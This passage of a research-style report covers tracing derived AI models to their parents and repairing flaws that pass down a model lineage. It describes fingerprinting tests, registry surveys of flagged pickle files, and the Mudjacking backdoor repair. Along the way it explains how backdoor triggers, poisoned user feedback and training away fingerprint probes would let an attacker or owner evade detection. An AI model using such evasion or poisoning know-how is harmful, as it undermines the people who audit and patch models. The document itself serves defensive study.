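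The publisher draws a random sample of passages $x_i$ from its training data and notes the step $t_i$ at which each appeared. It then obtains the probability that the suspect model $C$ assigns to each passage. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the publisher divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model $R$. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{C(x_i)}{R(x_i)},\; t_i\right),$$

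which a standard formula turns into an exact p-value. The correlation is tiny even for real descendants, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many passages. According to their appendix, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for children of the Pythia models, and between one and five million for children of the OLMo models. Their main text gives lower totals.

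The test covered 41 public fine-tunes. All 12 of the OLMo children had p-values below $10^{-4}$, and 25 of the 29 Pythia children had p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less. The four exceptions were among the smallest models, with about 1.4 billion weights. Three of them had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64, and these three had also become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. Long further training also weakened the signal. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, an OLMo model still had a p-value below $10^{-4}$, but only when the test used 256 million tokens of queries.

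The method also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The model was supposed to have been trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that version. They were correlated with the order of the original data ($p \approx 10^{-60}$).

To run the test, the publisher must have kept the order of its training data, which outsiders seldom have. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a publisher unwilling to release everything could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. A good reference model also makes the test more sensitive. In one trial with 20 million tokens, the p-value was $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with a sister model trained on nearly the same data in a different order, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 0.21 without a reference.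 A publisher whose training data resembles nobody else's may need far more queries.

Some online services return only text, without probabilities. The tester can then give the service the start of a passage and check whether it continues with the right token. With three million passages and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of about 0.0002 for OLMo-7B. The researchers estimated that testing one service to a p-value below 0.001 would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The estimate assumes 56 million one-token answers, and a provider might well block that many requests.

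### Comparing answers to chosen questions

Giving two models the same prompts and counting how often they agree takes much less compute, but unrelated models often agree as well. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier test of this kind to Pythia-1.4b. The model's next-token agreement was 0.80 with a separately trained sister model and 0.77 with one of its own fine-tunes. The test would have linked the sister to Pythia-1.4b with a p-value of about $10^{-5}$. That figure was misleading because the test compared the sister with models from other developers, which had less in common with Pythia-1.4b.

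More recent methods choose questions on which unrelated models are likely to differ. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which uses 300 pairs of words such as "cat" and "dog". For each pair, a search program takes an instruction to output a random word and adds a string of odd text, which it adjusts until the parent narrowly favours one of the two words and is unlikely to produce anything else. There is no reason to expect unrelated models to share these narrow preferences. The tester gives the same 300 prompts to the suspect and counts how many of its preferences match the parent's.

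The table shows the share of each parent's children that LLMPrint detected, as a range across five parents. The tester either had the suspect model's word probabilities or estimated them from 100 answers to each prompt.

| Kind of child | Detected with probabilities (%) | Detected from text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (463 models) | 90–97 | 87–96 |
| Quantized (230 models) | 88–96 | 81–98 |

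False-positive rates were at most 0.6 per cent when the test used probabilities and 1.5 per cent when it used only text. The method also detected 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to damage to the children, and the missed children of Mistral-7B had lost about 20 percentage points on standard benchmarks. But the missed children of a small DeepSeek model had lost only about 5, so the method can also miss children that still work fairly well.

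The cut-off for a match came from only 13 unrelated models. Doubling the number of answers per prompt to 200 raised the false-positive rate for one parent to 9.3 per cent, so a tester who changes any setting should recalibrate. An owner who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could train the preferences away and escape detection completely, but owners who knew only the general method seldom succeeded.

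*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for descent using multiple-choice questions that the parent gets wrong. Good models tend to give the same right answers, so a shared mistake is better evidence of descent. The method selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000 exam questions. On each one, the parent picks the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model usually picks a different one. The tester asks the suspect model each question four times, reordering the options each time, and calculates the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistake. The researchers call the set of questions that lead a model to a given option a decision region, and the test measures how much of the parent's regions the suspect has kept.

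On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 96.7 per cent of the time. The 87.8 per cent is an average over fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantized copies and distilled models. The distilled models were children of the parent that their developers trained further on another model's answers, so they still had the parent's weights. The result therefore doesn't show that Stemma can recognise a student with weights of its own.

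Zhang and colleagues ran four rival methods on the same pairs, and these detected only 7 to 19 per cent at the same false-positive rate. LLMPrint came last, but the researchers ran a reduced version, with 100 word pairs and a shorter search, because the full version would have taken over 240 days of GPU time. Much of the gap came from the chat template. Half the parents were plain text-completion models, while most suspects received prompts wrapped in a template. When the researchers removed the templates, a test of next-token agreement detected 81.6 per cent and Stemma detected 89.8 per cent. A method's detection rate in one study is therefore a poor guide to its performance on models that other people have set up differently.

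Stemma cannot work on a model too weak to answer multiple-choice questions, and an owner could evade it by training the model on the public exam its questions come from.

### Returning a set of possible ancestors

Unlike a publisher, who looks for a parent model's descendants, the owner of an undocumented model needs to find its ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a list of candidate ancestors, several of which may be real if the model came from a chain of fine-tunes or a merge. The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the model's own over many prompts. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than it would be if the distances were shuffled among the candidates. If it is, the procedure adds that candidate to the provenance set and repeats with the rest,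 stopping when no remaining candidate passes the test.

With enough prompts and a 5 per cent error level, the set should contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models of up to 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96 per cent of cases. It averaged 2.1 members, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

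The confidence level applies to the set as a whole, so it does not mean that each member has a 95 per cent chance of being an ancestor. It also does not cover ancestors missing from the list. The proof that the procedure finds exactly the right set assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the model than every unrelated candidate. The Pythia sisters show that this assumption can fail, and the set would then include an unrelated model. One extra name does little harm to an owner who wants to know whose security notices to follow.

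### False positives in a large registry

Suppose that a registry holds 2 million models, of which 5,000 descend from Heron, and that Heron's publisher runs a test with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives on all of them. The test finds 4,750 of the descendants. It also flags 1 per cent of the 1,995,000 other models, which is 19,950. Only 4,750 of the 24,700 flagged models are descendants, or about 19 per cent. In general, if $N$ is the number of models, $D$ the number of descendants, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of matches that are right is

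$$\frac{sD}{sD + f(N-D)}.$$

| False-positive rate | Descendants found | Other models flagged | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,750 | 19,950 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 4,750 | 1,995 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 4,750 | about 200 | 96% |

At 0.01 per cent almost every match is right, although the test still misses 250 descendants.

The studies of chosen questions are too small to establish a false-positive rate as low as 0.01 per cent. Stemma's 1 per cent rate corresponds to six false positives among 672 unrelated pairs. LLMPrint flagged none of 373 fine-tuned models unrelated to Llama 3 8B, but a test that wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of unrelated models would also flag none of 373 about one time in 20. To rule out rates above 0.01 per cent with the same confidence, researchers would need to test about 30,000 unrelated models and get no false positives.

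An exact test avoids the problem because the tester can set the false-positive rate directly. With a threshold of $10^{-8}$, the weight comparison would flag 0.02 unrelated models on average across the whole registry, and every related pair in the experiments had a p-value far below that threshold. The test would still flag Heron's siblings and ancestors, since they share weights with Heron.

The publisher could also narrow the search before testing. If filtering by the architecture listed in each model's files left 100,000 models, including every descendant, the 1 per cent test would flag only 950 unrelated models, and 83 per cent of its matches would be right. A quick query test followed by a weight comparison on the flagged models would also work, but even the query test would take substantial GPU time. Stemma takes 38 seconds of GPU time per suspect, or about 880 days for 2 million models,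 excluding loading time.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the publisher does next. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false claim of descent can cause legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should enforce a licence on Stemma's score alone. A mistaken security notice does less damage, but after 19,950 of them people would start ignoring new notices.

### Private models, and matches without the flaw

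The publisher of a parent model cannot test a derived model that a company fine-tuned and runs on its own machines, because the publisher has neither the weights nor a way to send queries. It can only announce the flaw and hope that the company knows which parent its model came from.

When the test can be run, a match shows that two models share weights, but the child may not have the parent's flaw. The Qwen child that had lost its BadNet backdoor, for example, would still match its parent. A model that doesn't match may still have the flaw, because a distilled student may have learned it from its teacher's answers.

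A publisher that knows a backdoor's trigger may do better to try it on every model it can query than to run a provenance test, since unrelated models will hardly ever respond. Even if the backdoor works only 2 per cent of the time, this takes the 149 attempts worked out earlier, fewer than the 160 questions Stemma needs. A provenance test is more useful when the flaw is hard to trigger or common among unrelated models. It also helps the publisher choose a repair, because a weight change made for Heron works only on a model that still has Heron's weights.

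## Surveys of flawed models in public registries

Laboratory experiments can show how a flaw passes from parent to child, but not how many published models have a flawed parent. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, and traced them into child models, other people's code, software packages and hosted applications.

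### Tracing the flagged models

The flags came from Insights DB, a database kept by the security company Protect AI, whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face. By April 2025 the database held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories. (A repository is the set of files published under one model's name.) Nguyen and colleagues used the flags it contained in January 2026, which covered three kinds of threat:

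- Deserialization threats are pieces of code hidden in a file, such as a pickle file, that run when someone loads it.
- Runtime threats are unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.
- Backdoor threats, in this database, are hidden changes to the model's architecture that manipulate its output when a trigger appears.

Nguyen and colleagues searched the `base_model` tags for the flagged models' names to find declared children. On a fine-tuned model, the tag begins with `base_model:finetune:`, followed by the parent's identifier (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the flagged models' names in public code on GitHub and in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small web applications.

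| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Code that its developers also publish as packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Parents of other models | 136 | 419 children, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged models had any declared children, and four models had 206 of the 419 children, almost half. Ultralytics/YOLO11 had 100, BARTBana_v5 had 50, medalpaca-7b had 32 and lxyuan/distilbert-student had 24. Downloads were even more concentrated, as the children of distilbert-student accounted for 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads across all children.

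The count of code repositories includes some harmless uses. The model that appeared most often, 976 times in 350 repositories, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A program can also contain a model's name without loading the model.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They found 553 places where the code would load a flagged model in a way that exposed the user to the threat it was flagged for. In 533 of these, the threat was code hidden in the model file. The program used a loading function without safeguards in 272 of those cases, and omitted or switched off an available safeguard in the other 261. None of the recurring patterns in the code checked where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. The researchers read the programs but did not run them, so they cannot say how often any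 hidden code ran.

### One flagged parent and its 24 children

Apart from test models, the flagged model that appeared most often in public code was lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text by sentiment. Users had downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Insights DB flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. Its name appeared 594 times across 449 repositories, including those of Spark NLP, a language-processing library, and Activepieces, an automation tool. 82 hosted applications also used it.

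Of the parent model's 24 children, four had moved to the safer safetensors format. The other 20 kept the `.bin` format, in which PyTorch saves weights as a pickle. The scanner had never checked most of the 24, but several had triggered warnings about the functions their pickle files import. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the flaw may have spread to the children.

However, a child model can keep the parent's file format without keeping its hidden code. After fine-tuning, the software writes the new weights to a new file. Even if that file is another pickle, it would not normally contain the old code unless the code had tampered with the developer's machine. All 20 of the `.bin` children could therefore be clean, while the computers used to train them had been exposed.

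Adapters are different because their users load the parent's own file every time. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 children are adapters, so the number whose users are directly exposed is unknown.

The warning about distilbert-student didn't appear on its child models because the scanner attaches its results to the files in one repository, and each child has its own repository and files. The `base_model` tag on a child's page gives the parent's name but not its security status, and the site doesn't pass flags between the two pages. Loading the parent by name in a program doesn't display the warning either. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with software packages, where tools such as `npm audit` and `pip-audit` check a project's dependencies against lists of known flaws. They found no comparable tool that warns a developer when a program loads a flagged model.

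A developer could trace a model's lineage by looking up the parent's page, then the grandparent's, and so on. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users said they traced lineage beyond the immediate parent. Fewer than 6 per cent of the 2,535 invitations led to a response. People who answer a survey about model documentation are probably more interested in it than most, so the true shares are probably lower.

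A notice to each child's developer could say that the parent's file was suspect and ask them to check their own machine and have the child scanned. This would be more accurate than copying the parent's flag to all 24 children, since many of those flags might have been false. The original warning applies in full to the hosted applications that load distilbert-student itself, but these are easier to protect because the publisher could replace the pickle with a safetensors file under the same name.

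### Whether the children inherited their flags

Of the 419 declared children of flagged models, 43 (about 10 per cent) were also flagged. The rate across the registry was about 1.2 per cent at most, based on 16,977 flagged models and at least 1.4 million scanned repositories. Children of flagged parents seem much more likely than other models to be flagged, but this is weak evidence that they inherited a flaw.

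One reason is that many children have not been scanned. If the scanner has checked a share $q$ of the 419, the rate among the checked children is

$$\frac{43}{419\,q}.$$

The true rate would be about 21 per cent if the survey had scanned half of the child models and 51 per cent if it had scanned a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues do not report what share it scanned. Most of distilbert-student's children were unscanned, so the true rate could be well above 10 per cent.

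The flags may also be wrong. They come from an automatic scanner, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings depend on its reliability. The scanner might flag the same harmless feature in a parent and its children, because developers who fine-tune the same model often use the same library and save their files in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which hidden code in pickle files got past existing scanners, so a child that was scanned and not flagged may still be unsafe.

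Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Some of the other parents may not have been scanned, but most of the flags on these child models probably concern something the child's own developer did. This makes sense for flaws in files, since each developer normally writes a new file.

The two searches also produced different counts, 57 and 43, and the difference is unexplained. The counts should have matched, because a flagged model with a flagged parent is also a flagged child of a flagged model. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture, but it makes the 10 per cent figure less precise than it looks.

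The survey provides very little evidence about flaws in weights. A file scanner looks for suspicious code and operations, but a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary-looking numbers. The database's backdoor category covers changes to the architecture, and the researchers found none of these in the part of the code sample that they checked against specific threats. Of the 289 flagged models in that part, 237 had deserialization threats and 59 had runtime threats (a few had both). The 10 per cent figure therefore cannot be compared with the survival rates in experiments on backdoored weights.

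### A comparison with software packages

Flaws in software packages are easier to trace. In their 2025 study of the language-model supply chain, Hu and colleagues collected 13,486 packages for building and running language models, along with 28,704 declared dependencies between them. They also gathered 7,151 records of security flaws, of which 180 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries. They then followed the dependencies layer by layer, from each flawed package to the packages that use it, then to the packages that use those, and so on. A critical flaw reached 142 packages on average at the second layer and peaked at about 238 at the third.

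These figures concern ordinary software, not models, and they measure exposure rather than harm. A package that depends on a flawed one is counted even if it never uses the faulty part. But package records are much more complete than those of a model registry, because a program may not run if its developer leaves out a dependency, whereas a fully fine-tuned model runs just as well when its `base_model` field is empty or wrong.

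### How many models declare a parent

Two counts from early 2026 found parents for fewer than 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories in March and found usable parent information in 25.8 per cent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models in February, or 29.4 per cent. The second figure is probably higher because that study also checked other fields, such as one in an adapter's configuration file, when the parent tag was missing. A year earlier, when the site had about 1.5 million models, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 30 per cent named a parent. The registry has grown quickly since then, but its lineage records do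 not seem to have become more complete.

Some models list no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but Lan and colleagues estimate that by 2025, 99.6 per cent of all models on the site were fine-tuned. If that is roughly right, nearly every model that lists no parent does have one, and the 419 declared children of flagged models are only part of the total. If the children of flagged models name their parents as rarely as other models do, there would be about 1,400 to 1,600 of them in total, though nobody has measured the rate for this group.

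Popular models have better records, but 54.3 per cent of the most downloaded fifth still lacked parent information, compared with more than 88 per cent of models below the 40th percentile. A publisher who searches for derived models by tag may therefore miss about half of the widely used ones, and will miss a larger share of the obscure ones. The site's metadata often lacked derivations even for the most popular models, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* used paid, trained annotators to record them for 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads.

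A model's record may name its parent without showing how the developer derived the model from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half lacked this information. A publisher with a patch needs to know how a model was derived to choose the right repair.

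Among the links whose type Wei and colleagues could determine, the numbers were:

| Kind of child | Models | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41 |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | 37 |
| Quantized | 124,908 | 19 |
| Merged | 14,455 | 2 |

Adapters are the largest group, which is encouraging because they are often easier to patch than full fine-tunes. But they are probably over-represented, since an adapter's configuration file usually contains the parent's name, whereas the developer of a full fine-tune has to remember to add it.

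A tag also names only a model's direct parent. Laufer and colleagues mapped the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found 146 models, only 18 of them direct children. To find the rest, IBM would have to search for the children of those 18, then for their children, and so on. If one model in the chain did not name its parent, the search would miss that model and everything below it. A child's model card (the description on its page) is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derived models have a card labelled as automatically generated.

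*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that the parent's name often appears in the text of the model card, so some missing links can be recovered from there. The rest require the provenance tests described earlier.

### How often the declarations are wrong

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that Hugging Face does not verify the `base_model` field. Lan and colleagues say that users frequently copy metadata from another repository or edit it in ways that misstate the true lineage. Nobody appears to have measured how often the field is wrong.

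Data from Wei and colleagues give a rough idea of how many records are unusable. They found a parent for 750,495 models, but their table of derived models adds up to about 653,000, some 97,000 fewer. The researchers had removed anomalous links, including those of models that named themselves as their own parent, and links whose type they could not determine. Links of undetermined type may be correct, so the 97,000 are not necessarily all errors. This kind of cleaning also misses parent names that are plausible but false.

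False claims about a model's origins have come to light mainly because someone chose to investigate. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of Llama3-V, which investigators showed in June 2024 to be substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. To test their own lineage tool on reliable cases, the two researchers used 15 models whose origins the publishers had confirmed in separate documents, because they did not trust the tags. Measuring the error rate for the whole registry would require comparing the tags of a large random sample of models with their weights.

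If a derived model's tag names the wrong parent, the publisher of the named model gets a false match when searching for derived models, and the publisher of the real parent misses one. Nguyen and colleagues' figures could contain both errors because they come from the same tags.

### How often publishers update their models

Finding a derived model helps only if its developer is willing to change it. The available figures on this are old. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 per cent of models had fewer than five commits (saved changes to a repository). Uploading the files and writing the page can take several commits, so many of these models had probably not changed since their release. A high number of commits doesn't prove that a model is well maintained, since some developers set their software to save a new commit after every training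 step.

Many commits also don't change the weights. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) classified 235,128 commits and found that the most common types concerned training infrastructure (73,438), output data (72,393) and project metadata (64,377). There seem to be no newer figures for the whole registry, and no figures for how often publishers replace weights to fix a known flaw.

A narrower study suggests that updates can be delayed or lost even within a single project. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the resulting models on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to appear on Hugging Face, and some fixes made on one site never reached the other.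 In the most common pattern, found in 39.4 per cent of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and delays were long, often because work continued on one site while the other was inactive.

In one Indonesian language project, for example, the developers corrected model names and changed the parent model in their GitHub code during July and August 2020. The Hugging Face page did not change until 22 September, and then received only a few of the updates. The researchers matched changes by timing rather than content, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on the real gap. The developers in this study were updating their own models, whereas a patch for a parent model has to reach people who may never have been in contact with its publisher.

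## An experiment on patching the parent model

A patch is easiest to deliver when the parent's provider runs the only copy, as with the feature-extraction service described earlier. Once the provider replaces that copy, every query goes to the new version. Liu and colleagues presented Mudjacking, a repair method for this situation, at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium. They call it the first method for removing backdoors from a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose parent like this one. Other researchers have since improved on it for some uses and found that it works less well on one kind of model.

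### What the customer reports

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the parent, so that any photograph with a white square in the corner gets a feature vector typical of trucks. A customer notices that their classifier has labelled a photograph of a cat "truck". Liu and colleagues have the customer send the provider both the misclassified cat, $x_b$, and another cat that the classifier gets right, $x_r$. The provider can then see that the parent produces very different vectors for two images that should have similar ones. Sending only the misclassified photograph and its wrong label would not help much, because the parent does not handle labels.

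The customer does not need to know whether an attacker caused the mistake, because the provider treats every report as a possible backdoor. When the researchers reported an ordinary mistake, the repair corrected it and left accuracy almost unchanged.

A customer who does not want to share the second photograph can send only its feature vector, and the provider generates an artificial image with nearly the same vector. The repair worked about as well this way, with an attack success rate of 2.60 per cent instead of 2.39. The customer still has to share the misclassified image.

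### Turning a report into a repair

Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector that the flawed parent returns for input $x$, and $h'(x)$ the vector from the patched parent. The provider starts with a copy of $h$ and trains it to reduce three losses, one for each of the goals listed earlier. Each loss uses cosine similarity, written $\operatorname{sim}$, with a minus sign in front, so it falls as two vectors become more alike.

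For effectiveness (fixing the reported mistake), the misclassified input should get a vector similar to that of the correctly classified one:

$$L_e = -\operatorname{sim}\big(h'(x_b),\, h'(x_r)\big).$$

For locality (leaving other inputs alone), the provider collects a set $V$ of clean, unlabelled inputs and compares their vectors before and after the repair:

$$L_l = -\frac{1}{|V|+1}\sum_{x \in V \cup \{x_r\}} \operatorname{sim}\big(h(x),\, h'(x)\big).$$

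For generalizability (fixing other inputs with the same trigger), adding the trigger should hardly change an input's vector. If $t$ is the trigger and $x \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger added, the loss is

$$L_g = -\frac{1}{|V|+1}\sum_{x \in V \cup \{x_r\}} \operatorname{sim}\big(h'(x \oplus t),\, h'(x)\big).$$

The provider minimises a weighted sum of the three,

$$L = L_e + \lambda_l L_l + \lambda_g L_g,$$

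and Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1 in their main experiments.

The locality loss stops the parent from returning the same vector for every input, which would score perfectly on effectiveness and generalizability but make the parent useless. When the researchers left this loss out, the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.59 to 48.50 per cent. Without the generalizability loss, the trigger still worked on 26.49 per cent of images. Without the effectiveness loss, the backdoor almost disappeared, but the classifier still got the reported image wrong.

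The generalizability loss requires the trigger, which the provider has to estimate from the report. The provider measures how different the two reported inputs look to the parent,

$$1 - \operatorname{sim}\big(h(x_b),\, h(x_r)\big),$$

then covers one part of the misclassified image at a time and measures again. Covering the white square should make the difference shrink sharply, because what remains is an ordinary picture of a cat. Each pixel gets a score for how much it contributes to the difference. A clustering program splits the pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the provider takes the high-scoring group as the trigger. For text, the same procedure scores words. The provider needs no access to the customer's classifier at any point.

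### How well the repair worked

Liu and colleagues tested the method on image and text parent models with five known kinds of backdoor. They measured clean accuracy, attack success, and the classifier's accuracy on inputs that contain the trigger. The last measure matters because a repair can stop the classifier from answering "truck" without enabling it to recognise the cat. The table gives each measure as a percentage, before and after the patch. CIFAR10 and STL10 are collections of small photographs in ten classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and SST-2 contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

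| Parent and classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR10, classifier for STL10 | 76.46 → 76.59 | 99.82 → 2.39 | 0.10 → 73.38 |
| Trained on CIFAR10, classifier for SVHN | 69.07 → 78.49 | 98.92 → 5.97 | 0.53 → 65.39 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, classifier for STL10 | 96.70 → 95.65 | 99.92 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 95.06 |
| BERT (a text model), classifier for SST-2 | 80.28 → 79.68 | 100.00 → 24.34 | 0.00 → 75.65 |
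| Trained on CIFAR10, classifier for STL10, trigger spread over the whole image | 75.17 → 75.40 | 83.14 → 59.82 | 4.10 → 18.43 |

The 24.34 per cent attack success rate for BERT looks worse than it is, because with only two classes every mistake on a triggered review counts as a success for the attacker, and the classifier got about 20 per cent of clean reviews wrong anyway. The SVHN repair is less complete than its low attack success rate suggests, since the classifier was still 13 percentage points less accurate on triggered images than on clean ones.

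The last row shows the weakest result. Its trigger changes every pixel too slightly for a person to see, and the estimation procedure could not recover it. When the researchers gave the provider the exact trigger, attack success fell to 7.35 per cent, so the problem here was the estimate, not the training that followed.

Two other attacks also defeated the standard procedure. When the attacker put the trigger in a random place in each image, attack success remained at 41.43 per cent after the patch. It fell to 3.50 per cent when the provider also placed the estimated trigger at random during the repair. When the attacker used two differently coloured triggers at random locations, attack success was still 38.42 per cent after a repair based on one report, but fell to 2.32 per cent after a second report showed the other trigger. In general, the provider needs a report for each trigger, so an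 attacker with many triggers could keep some in reserve. Repeated repairs also slightly reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 76.46 to 74.88 per cent in a separate test with three reports of the same backdoor.

The provider also needs clean data. In the CIFAR10 experiments, $V$ held 50,000 images, as many as the parent's training set. The researchers found that a tenth of that was usually enough, although for SVHN the accuracy on triggered images kept improving with more images. Images from other collections also worked. For CLIP, whose 400 million training pairs are not public, they used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection.

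Results on small images may be a poor guide to harder cases. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of the tests used simple visible patches as triggers. Selected defences performed substantially worse when the reviewers tried them on more difficult data and against stealthier attacks. Mudjacking's best-known figures come from this easy setting, but the CLIP result is more reassuring because CLIP is a large parent model that people actually use. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) also reports success against the type of backdoor used in the CIFAR10 and CLIP tests. Its distillation-based method cut attack success by more than 89.53 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

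### Why the customer cannot fix it alone

A customer might prefer to correct their own classifier rather than wait for the provider. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this without changing the parent. The table compares two of them with Mudjacking on the STL10 classifier.

| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46 | 99.82 | 0.10 |
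| Train the classifier further, with the reported image correctly labelled | 76.54 | 0.44 | 11.14 |
| Train the classifier on images containing the exact trigger, correctly labelled | 76.31 | 3.47 | 58.91 |
| Patch the parent with Mudjacking | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |

Further training with the reported image left the lowest attack success rate of any repair, but the classifier was then right about only 11 per cent of triggered images, roughly what guessing among ten classes would achieve. An attacker could therefore still cause errors, though not choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. Training with the exact trigger, which a customer would rarely know, made the classifier much more accurate, but still well short of what patching the parent achieved. This is probably because, as explained earlier, the damage is already in the classifier's input. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses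 in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) similarly argues that testers looking for backdoors should scan the parent and not only the classifiers built on it, since a parent's backdoor can affect many tasks.

Customers now have some alternatives that do not depend on the provider. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the parent's vector for an image with the vectors that other, trusted parents give for the same image. Independently trained parents tend to represent the same images as similar, so a strong mismatch suggests a backdoor, and a further network can then correct the vector before it reaches the classifier. This works without access to the parent's weights, but the customer has to run the trusted parents as well. A customer who has downloaded the parent can instead use the method in *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is designed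 for people with little computing power. It identifies the parts of the parent that seem trustworthy and builds the classifier on those.

### Why customers may have to retrain

A classifier trained on the old vectors may need retraining on the new ones. Liu and colleagues assume that the customer has done this when they give figures for the patched parent. They give no figures for an old classifier running on the new parent, which is what every customer would have on the day of the switch.

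The locality loss is meant to keep the old classifiers usable, but it only covers inputs like those in $V$. Results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, suggest that this may not be enough. After the patch and retraining, clean accuracy on SVHN rose by 9 percentage points for the parent trained on CIFAR10 and by 11 for one trained on STL10. Gains that large suggest that the vectors for house numbers had changed considerably. The provider's clean images showed animals and vehicles, so the locality loss constrained those vectors little. Customers whose data least resembles the provider's are probably the most likely to need to retrain their classifiers.

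Retraining a small classifier takes little computing power, but the customer must still have the training data and must send all of it (73,257 images for SVHN) to the provider again for new vectors. A provider could keep the old version available while customers retrain, but this would leave them exposed to the backdoor until they switch. Either way, the provider has to tell customers that the parent has changed, including those who never reported a problem.

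### False reports

Liu and colleagues assume that customers report honestly, and leave dishonest ones to future work. Dishonesty matters because one customer's report changes the parent for all the others. A malicious customer could send a photograph of a dog and one of a cat and claim that both show cats. The provider would then train the parent to give the two images similar vectors. It might also mistake the dog's distinctive features for a trigger and train the parent to ignore them. The locality loss would limit the damage on images like the provider's own. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm such a report could do.

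Experiments with other kinds of feedback give reason for concern. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied a language model trained on users' ratings of its answers. When malicious users rated false but plausible headlines highly, the model's agreement with such headlines reached 80.7 per cent, compared with 34 per cent without them. Its score on a general benchmark hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack. The attackers used many ratings rather than a single report, so the figures do not carry over to Mudjacking.

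In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested their own repair method on reports that an outsider had altered before they reached the defender. Two rounds of repair still removed the backdoor. But the altered reports contained the real trigger, so the test does not cover a customer who reports an invented flaw.

A provider could look at the two images before acting on a report. If the customer protects their privacy by sending only a feature vector for the second image, the provider cannot do this, and a false report is harder to catch. The provider could also add the estimated trigger to its own clean images. With a typical backdoor, the feature vectors of those images should all move towards the same point, whereas a dog's ears pasted onto other photographs would probably not have this effect. An honest report of an ordinary mistake would also fail this check, so failure would justify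 caution but would not prove bad faith.

### Children with their own altered copy

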